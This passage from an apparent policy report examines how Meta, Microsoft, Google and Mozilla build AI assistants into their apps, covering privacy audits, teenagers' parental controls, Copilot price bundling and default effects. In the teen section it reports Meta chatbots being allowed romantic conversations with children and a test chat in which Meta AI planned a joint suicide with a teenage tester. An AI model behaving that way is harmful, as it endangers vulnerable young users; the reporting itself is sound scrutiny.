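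Meta corrected both before launch. In all, it fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly, and explained why it left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits concluded that such systems can protect privacy if developers get a great many details right, but said two difficulties remain after the fixes. Protection against someone with physical access to the machines is incomplete, and outside researchers cannot yet fully rebuild the software to confirm that it matches what Meta publishes.

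These checks are better than those most AI features get, and Meta let the firms publish some embarrassing findings. But Meta hired both firms, and they examined the 2025 version of the system. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* cites the audits to confirm that the technology behind Incognito Chat and Side Chat meets strong standards, although the auditors did their work about a year before Meta released either feature. Side Chat can also search the web, which requires sending a query outside the sealed environment. Meta describes safeguards for this. Web search is on by default, but users can turn it off in the settings.

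Private Processing does not cover ordinary conversations with Meta AI or @Meta AI mentions in groups. Before Incognito Chat, Meta could read every conversation people had with its assistant, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Incognito Chat on WhatsApp*. Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026) recommends the new mode for sensitive questions, such as those about health and loans. But users have to choose it, and Meta can read the conversations of those who just tap the blue circle and type.

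WhatsApp's *Catch Up on Conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025) says that summaries are off until the user turns them on, and the company treats Writing Help the same way. Meta says it cannot see the content that these two features process. Oddly, the assistant whose conversations Meta can see has a permanent button that users cannot turn off. A reasonable explanation is that summaries use other people's messages in bulk, while the button does nothing until someone presses it. Still, the two opt-in features show that WhatsApp can ship AI features switched off.

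### Whether the assistant should start switched off

Knodel and eight colleagues at New York University and Cornell, including specialists in cryptography, AI and law, examined whether AI built into an encrypted app can process its messages without compromising the encryption. Their paper first appeared in December 2024, before the Meta AI button reached Europe and before Meta announced Private Processing. They were concerned partly because developers were running short of public text for training, which they thought might lead companies to reconsider keeping encrypted messages off limits.

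They conclude that using encrypted content to train a model that many people share is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. WhatsApp does not do this with ordinary messages, but it is debatable whether the recommendation covers Ruth's forwarded message. She wrote it under encryption, and Meta may now use it to improve its AI. Meta could answer that Daniel sent a new message to a new recipient, and that what he chose to send is no longer a private message between him and Ruth.

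The researchers recommend that providers process content on the user's own device where possible. Otherwise, nobody else should be able to see or use the content, and the system should use it only to fulfil that user's request. Private Processing comes close to this if it works as Meta says. The researchers also say that a provider should not claim end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party gets the content of any conversation by default. WhatsApp seems to meet this standard, because Meta AI gets nothing by default and WhatsApp's privacy page sets out the exceptions for the assistant and for messages to businesses.

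WhatsApp falls short of their advice on consent. They recommend that assistants in encrypted apps generally be off by default, and that providers activate them only after the user opts in. Someone who installed WhatsApp to talk to relatives would then have agreed only to messaging, and would decide separately whether to use the assistant. The factors they list for meaningful consent include how finely people can choose, how easily they can withdraw, how their choices hold up over time, and what the other members of a group have agreed to.

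WhatsApp would say that it already meets the aim of this advice, since Meta AI is "only 'on' when you choose to message it". That is a good answer for people who talk to the assistant alone, because an extra switch would further protect their data only by preventing mistakes. It is weaker for groups, where one person's action can send another person's words to Meta.

The argument about data also doesn't explain why the button has to stay for people who don't want it. Keeping the button visible helps people find the assistant, but a default-on button with an off switch would do that too. Shrishak accused Meta of "exploiting its existing market", and Italian and EU competition authorities have pursued that complaint under their own rules. When the BBC reported on the missing switch in April 2025, WhatsApp replied that "giving people these options is a good thing" and that it was always listening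 to feedback.

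## Meta AI for teenagers and the limits of parental controls

A 14-year-old with a WhatsApp account sees the same blue Meta AI circle as an adult, and can also reach the assistant on Instagram and Messenger. Meta announced several sets of parental tools between October 2025 and October 2026. As of early December 2026, none of them lets a parent remove Meta AI, though news reports often described them as ways to control or restrict it.

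Meta has offered teenagers two kinds of chatbot in the same apps. Meta AI is a general assistant, while AI characters have a persona, such as a celebrity or an invented friend. Users could also build their own characters with Meta's AI Studio tool. Nearly everything Meta has taken away from teenagers, or promised to let parents take away, concerns the characters.

### What came out in August 2025

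On 14 August 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described an internal document defining acceptable chatbot behaviour for Meta's staff and contractors. The rules applied to the assistant as well as the characters. They allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the examples mistaken, and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The rules show that people at Meta had considered the question and settled on a limit that hardly any parent would have chosen, though not how often a teenager got such an answer, since they covered only what Meta would tolerate.

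Two weeks later Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, published a risk assessment of Meta AI. Its testers worked with clinicians from a Stanford University mental-health lab and used accounts registered to teenagers to talk to the chatbot about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In one conversation the chatbot planned a joint suicide with the tester, and it raised the plan again in later chats. Common Sense rated the risk "unacceptable" and advised that nobody under 18 should use Meta AI. Geoffrey Fowler, the columnist who had tested My AI in 2023, reported the findings in the Washington Post and pointed out that parents could not disable the chatbot.

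The testers were adults looking for failures, and a teenager asking about homework would rarely encounter one, but even rare failures are serious when the subject is suicide. The results also concerned the assistant itself, which Meta later decided to keep. By the end of August, the company had told reporters that it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or romance with teenagers.

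On 11 September, the FTC sent orders for information to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) explains that such orders let the agency study an industry without bringing a case against anyone. According to Fortune (2025), the FTC wanted to know what, if anything, the companies had done to test how safe their chatbots were as companions, to limit young people's use of them, and to inform users and parents. The word "companions" fits characters better than a general assistant, but a question about limiting young people's use could easily cover whether a parent can switch a chatbot off.

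Fifteen months later, the FTC does not appear to have published any findings. This is not unusual, since its earlier study of how social media companies handle personal data took nearly four years. The agency has also begun investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and others over wider AI risks, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. That investigation has no clear link to the 2025 orders. So far, the 2025 inquiry has not changed what a parent can refuse.

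### Meta removed the characters and kept the assistant

On 17 October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with AI characters, or block particular characters (*Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, 2025). They did not promise a way to turn off Meta's AI assistant, which would "remain available" with protections suited to the user's age. Fortune (2025) reported that children's advocacy groups were sceptical of Meta's announcements that week.

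The switch for characters was due to reach Instagram early in 2026. But on 23 January, Meta said it would stop all teenagers from using AI characters in its apps until it had built a new version. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's date of birth or whom Meta's age-prediction software judged to be a teenager. Meta said it wanted the promised controls to apply to the new characters. Gulf News' *WhatsApp is introducing accounts for under-13s with full parental control* connects the pause to reports of inappropriate conversations with minors, which may also have been a reason.

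According to Meta's *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*, a help page current in mid-2026, teenagers could still chat only with Meta AI and not with characters, and there is no sign that the characters have come back since. Parents therefore apparently never had a use for the one real off switch Meta had promised them, which was for the characters.

Meta gave parents more information about teenagers' use of the assistant, and stricter filters. Since April 2026, parents who use supervision, the setting that links their account to their child's, can see which topics the teenager raised with Meta AI over the past seven days. They see up to ten topics, but not the questions or answers. In Meta's example, a teenager's question about how to help a friend whose siblings ignore him would appear as "Relationships". A question about the teenager's own sexuality would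 probably appear under the same heading, since that category includes "self-identity". "Health and Well-being" covers both exercise and drug use.

These broad labels protect teenagers' privacy, and teenagers can see the list too. But the labels also make it hard for a parent to tell a worrying week from an ordinary one. In July 2026, Meta partly addressed this by starting to alert supervising parents if a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with the assistant, according to *Meta AI can now alert parents when their teens discuss self-harm* (Lovejoy, 2026). In October, Meta extended supervision to its separate Meta AI app, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

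The default filter, "13+", is inspired by film ratings, and a stricter option, "Limited Content", further restricts what the assistant will discuss. Meta first described the default as PG-13, an American film rating, but changed the wording after an agreement with the Motion Picture Association, which runs the ratings. The association did not help design the settings and does not rate anything on Instagram, so a parent who sees "13+" is relying on Meta's judgment of what suits a 13-year-old.

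Parents can also limit a teenager's total time on an app, to as little as 15 minutes a day, and schedule breaks. These limits reduce use of the assistant, but they also reduce use of everything else in the app. A parent who wants to keep a child away from the chatbot would have to restrict the child's contact with friends too.

### What the WhatsApp controls restrict

WhatsApp's controls for teenagers followed on 30 September 2026, and some of the first reports overstated them. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp officially launches parental controls for teens* (2026) opens by stating that parents can "control access to Meta AI", but the control it later describes is narrower. Parents choose between the default 13+ setting and a stricter one that reduces what the assistant can discuss. Lacsina's *WhatsApp gives parents new controls over teens* calls the stricter setting Limited Content.

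To set up the controls, a parent scans a QR code to link the two accounts and enters the teenager's date of birth. The parent then chooses a PIN, which the teenager needs to loosen the settings. The controls also cover who can see the teenager's profile photo, who can add the teenager to groups, and how the teenager uses Channels and Status. Parents can get a notification when the teenager joins or leaves a group, or when one of the teenager's groups grows sharply, but they cannot read messages. The controls end automatically when the teenager turns 18. WhatsApp is releasing them gradually, so some families may not have them yet.

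Neither Meta AI setting removes the blue circle or the assistant. The WhatsApp controls also do not seem to include the topic lists that parents get for Instagram. A parent who picks Limited Content therefore makes the assistant more cautious, but has no way of knowing whether the child uses it.

Meta offers a version of WhatsApp without the assistant only for younger children. In March 2026, WhatsApp introduced parent-managed accounts for pre-teens, which allow messaging and calling but leave out Meta AI (Help Net Security, *WhatsApp is giving parents peace of mind over their kids’ privacy*). These accounts are limited to children under 13, or under the local minimum age for WhatsApp. Since Meta can leave the assistant out, keeping it for teenagers is a policy choice.

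In January 2024, by contrast, Snap let parents who use Family Center, its supervision tool, stop My AI from replying to their child, although My AI stays in the app.

### Why Meta keeps the assistant available

Mosseri and Wang argue that AI can help teenagers with difficult school subjects and with learning skills such as coding and graphic design. In January 2026 Meta again described the assistant as a source of "helpful information and educational opportunities". The company has also argued that parental oversight works better than blanket bans. Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, takes a similar view in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), favouring parental controls and safeguards against documented harms and warning against cutting children off from useful tools.

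There is a good case for keeping Meta AI available to teenagers. Most questions teenagers ask an assistant are probably harmless, and some are useful. A teenager who lost access to Meta AI could switch to a chatbot that their parents cannot supervise. Meta made the same point about social media in August 2026, saying that teenagers restricted on one app "simply move to another".

These are reasons to keep the assistant available to teenagers in general, but they do not explain why a parent cannot take it away from their own child. Meta was ready to give parents this power over AI characters, and using it on the assistant would not affect anyone else's child. The company does not seem to have given a reason for the difference. It may regard the assistant as a basic part of its apps, like search, and it has a commercial interest in getting young people used to its AI.

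### How many parents use the controls

Parental controls, however good, protect only the children whose parents turn them on, and Meta does not regularly publish how many do. In January 2024 the Washington Post reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. Of those, the Post said, only a single-digit percentage had a parent who had changed any setting. Together, these figures mean that fewer than 1% of teenagers on Instagram had a parent who had changed a setting.

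Snap's figures were even lower. Its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told a US Senate hearing that month that about 200,000 parents used Family Center and about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's. Snapchat had about 20 million teenage users in the United States, so the tool reached around 2% of them. The parental block on My AI, then a few weeks old, could cover only those teenagers.

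These figures are old, and use of supervision has risen since. In April 2026, Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026) reported that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, but Meta gave no starting number. If the share was still 10% in 2025 and then rose to 25%, three-quarters of teenagers would still have no supervision.

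Some of the growth may also have little to do with worried parents. According to Meta's guidance for families, a teenager on Instagram who wants a setting looser than 13+ needs a parent's permission, which parents can give only if they have supervision switched on. Some teenagers have presumably asked their parents to enrol for that reason. Enrolment figures would not distinguish these families from those that wanted stricter rules.

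Because few parents use supervision, controls that parents have to find and switch on are a weak remedy on their own, and the defaults Meta sets for everyone matter far more. Low take-up does not prove that parents are content with those defaults. Some may never have heard of supervision, and others may trust their child or find the set-up tiresome.

### Who can agree for a teenager

A company that wanted real consent to its assistant would have to decide whether the teenager or the parent should give it. Teenagers have a better claim than the debate over parental controls suggests. A 16-year-old who may choose friends on Instagram can presumably decide whether to ask a chatbot about photosynthesis. Some teenagers also have questions they would not want a parent to see. British data-protection law lets children consent to online services' use of their data from the age of 13. The argument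 for letting teenagers decide is weakest in a crisis, when they are badly placed to judge whether the chatbot is helping, and Common Sense found the worst answers in such conversations. Teenagers who don't want the assistant cannot turn it off either.

Parents know their own child, and families differ in what they think suitable. But parents' judgment matters only if they use the controls, and the evidence is that most have not. On WhatsApp the parent also needs the teenager's phone for a moment, which a reluctant teenager can put off. Some teenagers have no adult who can do this, and others need help dealing with the parent. Even parents who complete every step can choose only how strict the assistant will be. Neither they nor the parents who do nothing have agreed to the assistant being there.

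The people who design the product can protect teenagers whose parents do nothing. Meta did this in January 2026, when it removed characters for every teenager without waiting for parents to act. Its settlement with 52 American attorneys general, which Meta announced on 26 August 2026 and which still needed court approval, would also protect teenagers by default. Those on Instagram and Facebook would get a two-hour daily limit, which they could turn off only with a parent's permission, and a block between midnight and 6 am. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) quotes James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, as saying the lesson is "build child safety in, or courts and legislatures will make you".

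Meta (2026) does not mention the AI assistant in its summary of the settlement terms. Direct messages are exempt from the time limits so that teenagers can keep in touch with friends and family, but Meta does not specify whether a chat with Meta AI counts as a direct message. The settlement does not cover WhatsApp.

A protective default takes the place of consent, and its quality depends on the people who set it. Meta's staff also approved the rules that Reuters published. Software that guesses ages will put some adults under teenage restrictions and miss some teenagers. These problems are reasons for outsiders to check the defaults, but they don't make parental controls more useful to families who never open them.

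Meta could also leave the assistant off until someone asks for it. If only parents could turn it on, at the take-up rates above most teenagers would be shut out, and only those with attentive parents would get its homework help. It would be better to let teenagers turn the assistant on themselves, with the 13+ protections in place, and to let parents block it. Teenagers who want it would lose almost nothing, and those who don't would no longer have it on their screens. The assistant's answers would be no safer for teenagers who turned it on, so Meta would still need its current protections.

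## Bundles and off switches at Microsoft, Google and Mozilla

Meta does not charge for its assistant, but Microsoft raised prices when it added Copilot to the home versions of its office programs. Australian subscribers who did nothing paid up to 45% more, and the emails announcing the change did not mention a cheaper plan without Copilot. Yet Microsoft backed down in less than three weeks over Recall, a Windows feature that records the screen. Google lets Gmail users turn off AI features, but they lose other functions too. Mozilla gave Firefox users a single switch to turn off AI features after many of them complained.

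### The plan behind the cancel button

Microsoft 365 Personal is a subscription to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote, with cloud storage and security software. The Family version covers up to six people. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft announced that it would add Copilot, which drafts text and analyses data, to both plans in Australia and raise their prices when each subscription next renewed. The annual price of Personal rose from A$109 to A$159, and that of Family from A$139 to A$179. Microsoft extended the bundle to most of the world, at varying prices, in January 2025.

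Microsoft then emailed about 2.7 million Australians whose subscriptions renewed automatically. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), the filing that opened the Australian competition and consumer regulator's court case, describes two emails. At least 30 days before renewal, Microsoft told subscribers that the new price would apply unless they cancelled or turned off recurring billing. A week before renewal, it repeated the price and the option to cancel.

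Subscribers also had a third option, a "Classic" plan with the same programs at the old price and no Copilot. To find it, they had to sign in to their Microsoft account, open the subscriptions page and select "Cancel subscription", and only the next page offered Classic. Microsoft did not mention the plan in either email, in the October announcement or on the web pages where it sold subscriptions. People who relied on Word, or kept years of photographs in Microsoft's cloud storage, had good reason not to select "Cancel subscription" just to see what came next. Some people did, and the ACCC says their reports and discussions on Reddit helped it discover the plan.

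The regulator sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025. It alleges that Microsoft misled subscribers by telling them that they had to accept Copilot and pay the higher price to keep their subscription, and that their only other choice was to cancel. It also alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid Classic because it knew that many consumers were sceptical of Copilot. The ACCC set out no evidence for that motive in its short filing. It wants penalties, compensation for subscribers and court orders governing Microsoft's conduct. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained or, if the court cannot work out the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

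All three allegations depend on Microsoft having offered Classic, a plan without Copilot. If it had offered no such plan, its emails would have been accurate and the ACCC would have had no case of this kind. Consumer law here penalises a company for concealing a choice but does not require it to offer one. Microsoft could probably have avoided the lawsuit by adding a sentence about Classic to each email.

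### An apology and a defence

Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft (2025) apologised to its Australian subscribers. It said it could have been clearer about Classic, the plan without AI, to all subscribers, "not just to those who opted to cancel their subscription". Subscribers who switched to Classic by 31 December 2025 would get a refund of the price difference, backdated to their first renewal after 30 November 2024.

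The remedy was also an opt-out, because subscribers who did nothing stayed on Copilot at the higher price. Those who missed the email, or set it aside over Christmas, got no refund. Microsoft had to resend the email because the first version contained a broken link to the Classic page, according to Digital Watch's *ACCC lawsuit triggers Microsoft’s rethink and apology on Copilot subscription communications*. Digital Watch reports that Microsoft also contacted subscribers in New Zealand, but that it was unclear whether people in Malaysia, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand would get anything.

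iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* puts the possible cost of refunds at up to A$175 million. That is about what Microsoft would owe if all 2.7 million people had paid monthly for Personal, at A$5 extra for thirteen months, and every one of them had switched. The real total must be far lower, since many paid annually, Family cost less extra, and plenty of people will not have replied. Microsoft does not seem to have said how many did.

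Microsoft has been less apologetic in court. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (July 2026), an analysis by the Australian law firm Maddocks, sets out its defence. Microsoft admits that its emails and October announcement did not mention Classic, but argues that continual improvement is central to a software subscription, so Copilot was no more a separate product than any earlier update. It calls Classic a "retention offer", a temporary plan for people who were already leaving. Such offers are common, and few customers expect companies to advertise them. Microsoft also says that both emails directed readers to the page for managing their subscription, and that by January 2025 it had published a blog post and a support article mentioning Classic.

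The retention argument is the best of these. Microsoft warned that Classic might not get new features and planned to discontinue it, so it was worth a little less than the old subscription. But a discount for departing customers usually makes the current product cheaper, whereas Classic let people keep what they already had at the price they already paid. Someone reading an email about a price rise most wants to know about that option. Maddocks expects Microsoft to have difficulty with its main arguments, because Australian courts look at a message's overall impression on an ordinary consumer. Under that test, the January blog post helps only subscribers who read Microsoft's blog. There was no sign of a judgment by early December 2026.

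Regulators elsewhere are investigating the same conduct. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) opened an investigation in June that bears more directly on consent. It objected that Microsoft appeared to have moved customers to the more expensive plan by default, and said that the way the company informed them might amount to an "aggressive practice" that unduly restricted their freedom of choice. In Britain, a year of Personal costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without, and Microsoft no longer sells Classic to new customers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*. The CMA, the British competition and consumer regulator, began investigating on 27 July whether Microsoft's messages before renewal were misleading, according to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026). It has made no finding and plans its next update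 by the end of the year.

### Switching Copilot off without changing plan

Subscribers who stay on the more expensive plan can turn Copilot off, but they still pay for it. According to Microsoft's help pages, each desktop program has an "Enable Copilot" checkbox, and clearing it disables the icon and every Copilot function in that program on that computer. Someone who uses Word, Excel and PowerPoint on two computers therefore has to clear six boxes. Removing the icon from the toolbar is quicker, but Copilot still opens from the shortcut menu. According to an answer on the Microsoft Learn forum, the phone and web versions have no such control.

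Maddocks dates the checkbox to January 2025, so Australians apparently had Copilot for more than two months before they could switch it off this way. At first the checkbox appeared only in Word, as the technology journalist Ed Bott complained that month.

Users can also remove Copilot from all the programs at once through an older privacy setting, by turning off "experiences that analyze your content". This also disables suggested replies in Outlook, text predictions in Word, design suggestions in PowerPoint and automatic descriptions of images, according to another answer on Microsoft Learn. Blind people rely on such descriptions, so a user who prepares documents for a blind colleague would have to give up an important, unrelated feature to refuse Copilot.

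Finding Classic has remained hard for at least one customer. *Opting Out of Microsoft 365's Copilot AI* (Tsai, 2025) describes how Michael Tsai, a software developer in the United States, cancelled a $69.99 subscription in January 2025 and was shown only more expensive plans. After more than an hour of online chat, a support agent told him he could switch only at renewal. When he tried again at renewal in November 2026, more than a year after Microsoft's apology to Australians, Classic still did not appear, and Microsoft offered him two free months of the Copilot plan instead. One case shows little about how often this happens. A reader commenting on the same page did find Classic after turning off recurring billing, though having to discover the right order of steps is a poor way to choose a plan.

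### Recall

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a leading feature of its Copilot+ PCs, a new class of Windows laptop with chips built for AI. Recall would save a picture of the screen every few seconds and extract the text, so that the owner could search months of activity in ordinary words, for example to find a half-remembered web page. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default. A set-up screen would describe Recall and let the owner tick a box to open its settings later, but the owner could not decline Recall on that screen.

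Microsoft thought it had dealt with privacy because Recall's screenshots stayed on the laptop and the company never received them. It probably also had a practical reason for turning Recall on by default. Someone who turned it on only after losing a web page would find no record of that page.

Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who had once worked at Microsoft, got Recall running before its release and found that it kept the extracted text in an ordinary, unencrypted database in the user's own folder. Disk encryption protected the file only until the owner logged in, after which any malicious program running under the owner's account could copy it. Alexander Hagenah, another researcher, then published TotalRecall, a small tool that copied the database and sorted the results. Microsoft had also acknowledged that Recall would not hide passwords or bank details on the screen. Britain's ICO,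 which had just closed its case against Snap, said it was making enquiries.

On 7 June, eighteen days after the announcement, Microsoft made Recall opt-in. The set-up screen would ask owners whether they wanted it, and it would stay off unless they agreed. Opening the archive would require a face scan, fingerprint or PIN. The following week, days before the first Copilot+ PCs were due on sale, Microsoft withdrew Recall from them and sent it back for testing.

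When testers noticed in early September 2024 that they could apparently uninstall Recall, Microsoft called this a bug. But by the end of the month David Weston, who led Windows security, had confirmed that people could remove Recall completely. He also described a redesign that encrypted Recall's archive, processed it in a protected part of the computer and filtered out passwords and card numbers. Recall reached the public in April 2025, nearly a year late.

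When a laptop's owner opts in to Recall, the people they message have not consented. A friend's disappearing message might vanish from the owner's phone but survive in the laptop's Recall archive. In response, the encrypted messaging app Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows version by default in May 2025. It used a technique meant for copyrighted films, because Microsoft gave app makers no simpler way to keep their windows out of Recall. The block made Signal harder to use for people who rely on screen readers or take screenshots for ordinary reasons.

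### Gmail's shared switch

As of late 2025, Gmail had no separate switch for Gemini. People with personal accounts had to use a setting called "smart features", which Google introduced in 2020, before Gemini existed. One part of the setting covered Gmail, Chat and Meet. Two others controlled whether Google could use the same content in its office programs and in other services such as Maps.

Turning off the first part stops Gemini's summaries and drafting help, but also suggested replies, automatic spelling and grammar correction, and the sorting of mail into tabs such as Promotions and Social. People who have relied on those tabs for a decade would see advertisements mixed in with email from their bank.

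Suppose a user would pay $2 a month to be rid of Gemini in Gmail and $5 a month to keep the sorted inbox and spelling correction. With separate switches, the user would turn off Gemini and keep the rest. With a single switch, the user would leave everything on, because the other features are worth more to them than being rid of Gemini. In Google's records, this user would look the same as someone who loves Gemini. A company can therefore truthfully report that few people opt out while knowing very little about how many would like to.

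Google can reasonably defend using a single switch, because all these functions work by analysing the text of people's mail, and someone who objects to that would want all of them to stop. But the switch doesn't suit a user who has been happy with a spelling checker for years and only wants to stop a chatbot summarising messages from family. The GDPR's idea of granularity points towards separate choices. Google evidently takes European law seriously here, since it leaves smart features off by default in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Japan, and on by default in the United States.

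In November 2025 a user sued Google in a federal court in California. The complaint, *Thele v. Google*, alleges that Google turned on Gemini across Gmail, Chat and Meet in October without asking, and so gained access to private messages in breach of a 1967 state law against recording confidential communications without consent. The current status of the suit is unclear. When a claim spread online in November that Google was training Gemini on people's mail, the company denied it and said it had not changed anyone's settings. If that is right, the plaintiff's difficulty is that Google set the default years earlier for another purpose, and it now enables an assistant that users did not have in mind when they left the setting unchanged.

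The British consumer organisation Which? explains the separate controls in the Gemini app. Google keeps conversations for 72 hours even when the user has turned off the activity setting, and says it needs to do so to reply and to keep Gemini safe. Another screen lists the apps that Gemini can draw on, which the user has to disconnect one at a time. On the phone that Which? used, these included Google's office apps, YouTube and WhatsApp.

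### Firefox

On 16 December 2025 Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, Mozilla's new chief executive, wrote that Firefox would become a "modern AI browser". He also promised in the post that AI would always be a choice that people could easily turn off, but many Firefox users noticed only the plan for an AI browser. Some said on Reddit and Mastodon that they were moving to other browsers. Within days Jake Archibald, who works on Firefox, replied that the browser would get an option to disable every AI feature, which staff were calling the "AI kill switch". Mozilla shipped it ten weeks after the post as a toggle named "Block AI enhancements".

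Firefox's toggle avoids the main faults of the others because it is free and blocking AI doesn't affect spelling, bookmarks or tabs. Users still have to opt out, although most of Firefox's AI features do little until someone opens them.

It is unclear how many people have used Firefox's option to block AI. Any count could be too low, because the users most likely to block AI are also the most likely to have stopped Firefox from reporting their settings to Mozilla. A low count could also mean that people who dislike AI had already stopped using Firefox.

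### What made the companies move

Security research changed a design fastest. Beaumont and Hagenah could show the flaw to anyone with a test machine, and Microsoft could not answer a working tool by saying that Recall was optional. It also helped that Recall was not yet on sale, ran only on new laptops, and had no customers paying for it separately. Microsoft was also under pressure over security after an American government review had blamed it for letting Chinese hackers into officials' email. A lack of consent is harder to demonstrate than a security flaw, and without the exposed database Recall might well have shipped switched on.

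Microsoft responded to the Australian lawsuit almost as quickly, but it changed its emails and refunds more than its product. Copilot is still in the standard plan, and subscribers still have to choose Classic to get the old price. More money was at stake here, because each subscriber who did nothing paid an extra A$40 or A$50 a year. Dare Obasanjo, a technology commentator whom Tsai quotes, suggested that Microsoft and Google had both bundled AI into office software and raised prices either because too few people had bought it separately or because the companies expected customers to accept the increase once they had tried the AI. In either case, a prominent option without AI would cost them money.

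Mozilla had more to fear from people leaving. Only a small percentage of internet users have Firefox, and most of them deliberately chose it and can install another browser in minutes. By contrast, Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, called Office programs essential to many people's lives and pointed to the lack of substitutes. Commenters on Tsai's page disagreed. One intended to drop Office rather than pay $100 a year, while another thought that nothing else would do for a serious spreadsheet user.

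Mozilla's values may explain part of its decision, since Enzor-DeMeo had promised an off switch before anybody complained. The complaints seem to have affected how complete the switch was and how soon it came. By the end of 2025, neither user anger nor a lawsuit had led Google to add a separate switch for Gemini in Gmail. The only protection came from the default settings in countries with stricter privacy laws. Americans who want the same protection have to turn off smart features themselves, and they lose their inbox tabs when they do.

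## Evidence on defaults and minors' use of AI

Google turns Gmail's smart features off by default in Europe and on by default in the United States. This difference matters only if people tend to leave such settings alone. Researchers have studied this tendency, called the default effect, for decades, mostly in organ donation, pensions and shopping. Surveys show that most British and American teenagers now use AI chatbots. Together, this evidence only partly supports the conclusion that teenagers use chatbots because companies put them in apps they already had.

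### Organ donors and pension savers

In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, behavioural scientists at Columbia University, asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Some imagined moving to a state where people were donors only if they signed up. Others imagined a state where everybody was a donor unless they objected, and the rest chose with no preset answer. Changing the preset answer took one click. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), a later paper on how decision time affects defaults, reports that 42% of the people who had to sign up agreed to donate, compared with 82% of those who had to object and 79% of those with no preset answer.

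Most people in this experiment were willing to donate when they had to decide, so the opt-out default reflected their preferences better than the opt-in default did. Leaving an AI assistant on by default could misrepresent users' preferences if most of them would decline it when asked. The only way to find out is to ask some users with no answer preset.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Where people had to sign up, the share who counted as organ donors ranged from about 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands. Where they had to object, it ranged from 86% in Sweden to almost 100% in Austria. The Netherlands, with a population of under 16 million, had mailed more than 12 million letters asking people to register, without changing the share. This suggests that companies that respond to complaints about a default by emailing people about their settings may change little.

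The effect on actual donations was much smaller. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that presuming consent raised donations by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 donors per million people, after allowing for differences in hospitals, education and religion. Families can still object, and doctors may hesitate to rely on a default. The 2019 review *Does changing defaults save lives?* treats presumed consent as one of many factors and stresses investment in the hospital services that recover and transplant organs.

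Pensions work differently because an employee, once enrolled, pays in every month without doing anything further. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found in 2001 that 86% of new employees joined a retirement plan when it was the default, compared with 50% when it was not. Microsoft's Copilot price rise resembles the pension plan, since subscribers who did nothing paid more. The blue circle in WhatsApp is closer to the donor register, because it makes Meta AI available to almost everyone but nothing reaches Meta until somebody taps it and types.

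### How much the effect varies

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) give the broadest summary of this research in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. They gathered every study they could find that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of the same choice, which gave them 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. The smallest had 51 participants and the largest 41,952, more than half of the total.

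On average, presetting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations (the gap between the groups relative to the variation within them). In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, agreement was about 27 percentage points higher when people had to opt out than when they had to opt in. The effect of defaults is much larger than the effects other reviews have found for plate sizes or nutrition labels.

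The results behind the average varied widely. In 46 of the 58, people clearly chose the preset option more often, in ten there was no clear effect, and in two people chose it less often. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger in consumer choices, the category closest to an AI feature in an app, and smaller in environmental ones. *The Limits of Defaults* adds that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the famous early studies.

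Jachimowicz and colleagues finished their literature search in May 2017, years before companies put chatbots in messaging apps, and included only choices that people could reverse. WhatsApp users cannot remove the Meta AI button, so they currently have no such choice to study, though research on defaults can help predict how many would keep the button if they could turn it off.

### Effort, endorsement and the reference point

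Researchers usually give three reasons why people stay with a preset option. One is that changing it takes effort and keeping it takes none. Chile once let people leave its donor register by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, and later required a notarised statement. Clearing six boxes to switch off Copilot on two computers, or changing a privacy setting in every WhatsApp chat, also takes effort, though less than getting a notarised statement.

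People also read a preset option as a recommendation. Angus, a 13-year-old interviewed for *Children's Media Lives* (2026), a study for the British communications regulator Ofcom, trusted Google's AI summaries because "they're a multibillion-dollar company" that would not risk its reputation over them. A child who finds a chatbot at the top of their friends list could easily conclude that somebody responsible had decided it was suitable. People who distrust whoever chose the preset are less likely to take it as a recommendation, which may be why some adults resent Meta's button.

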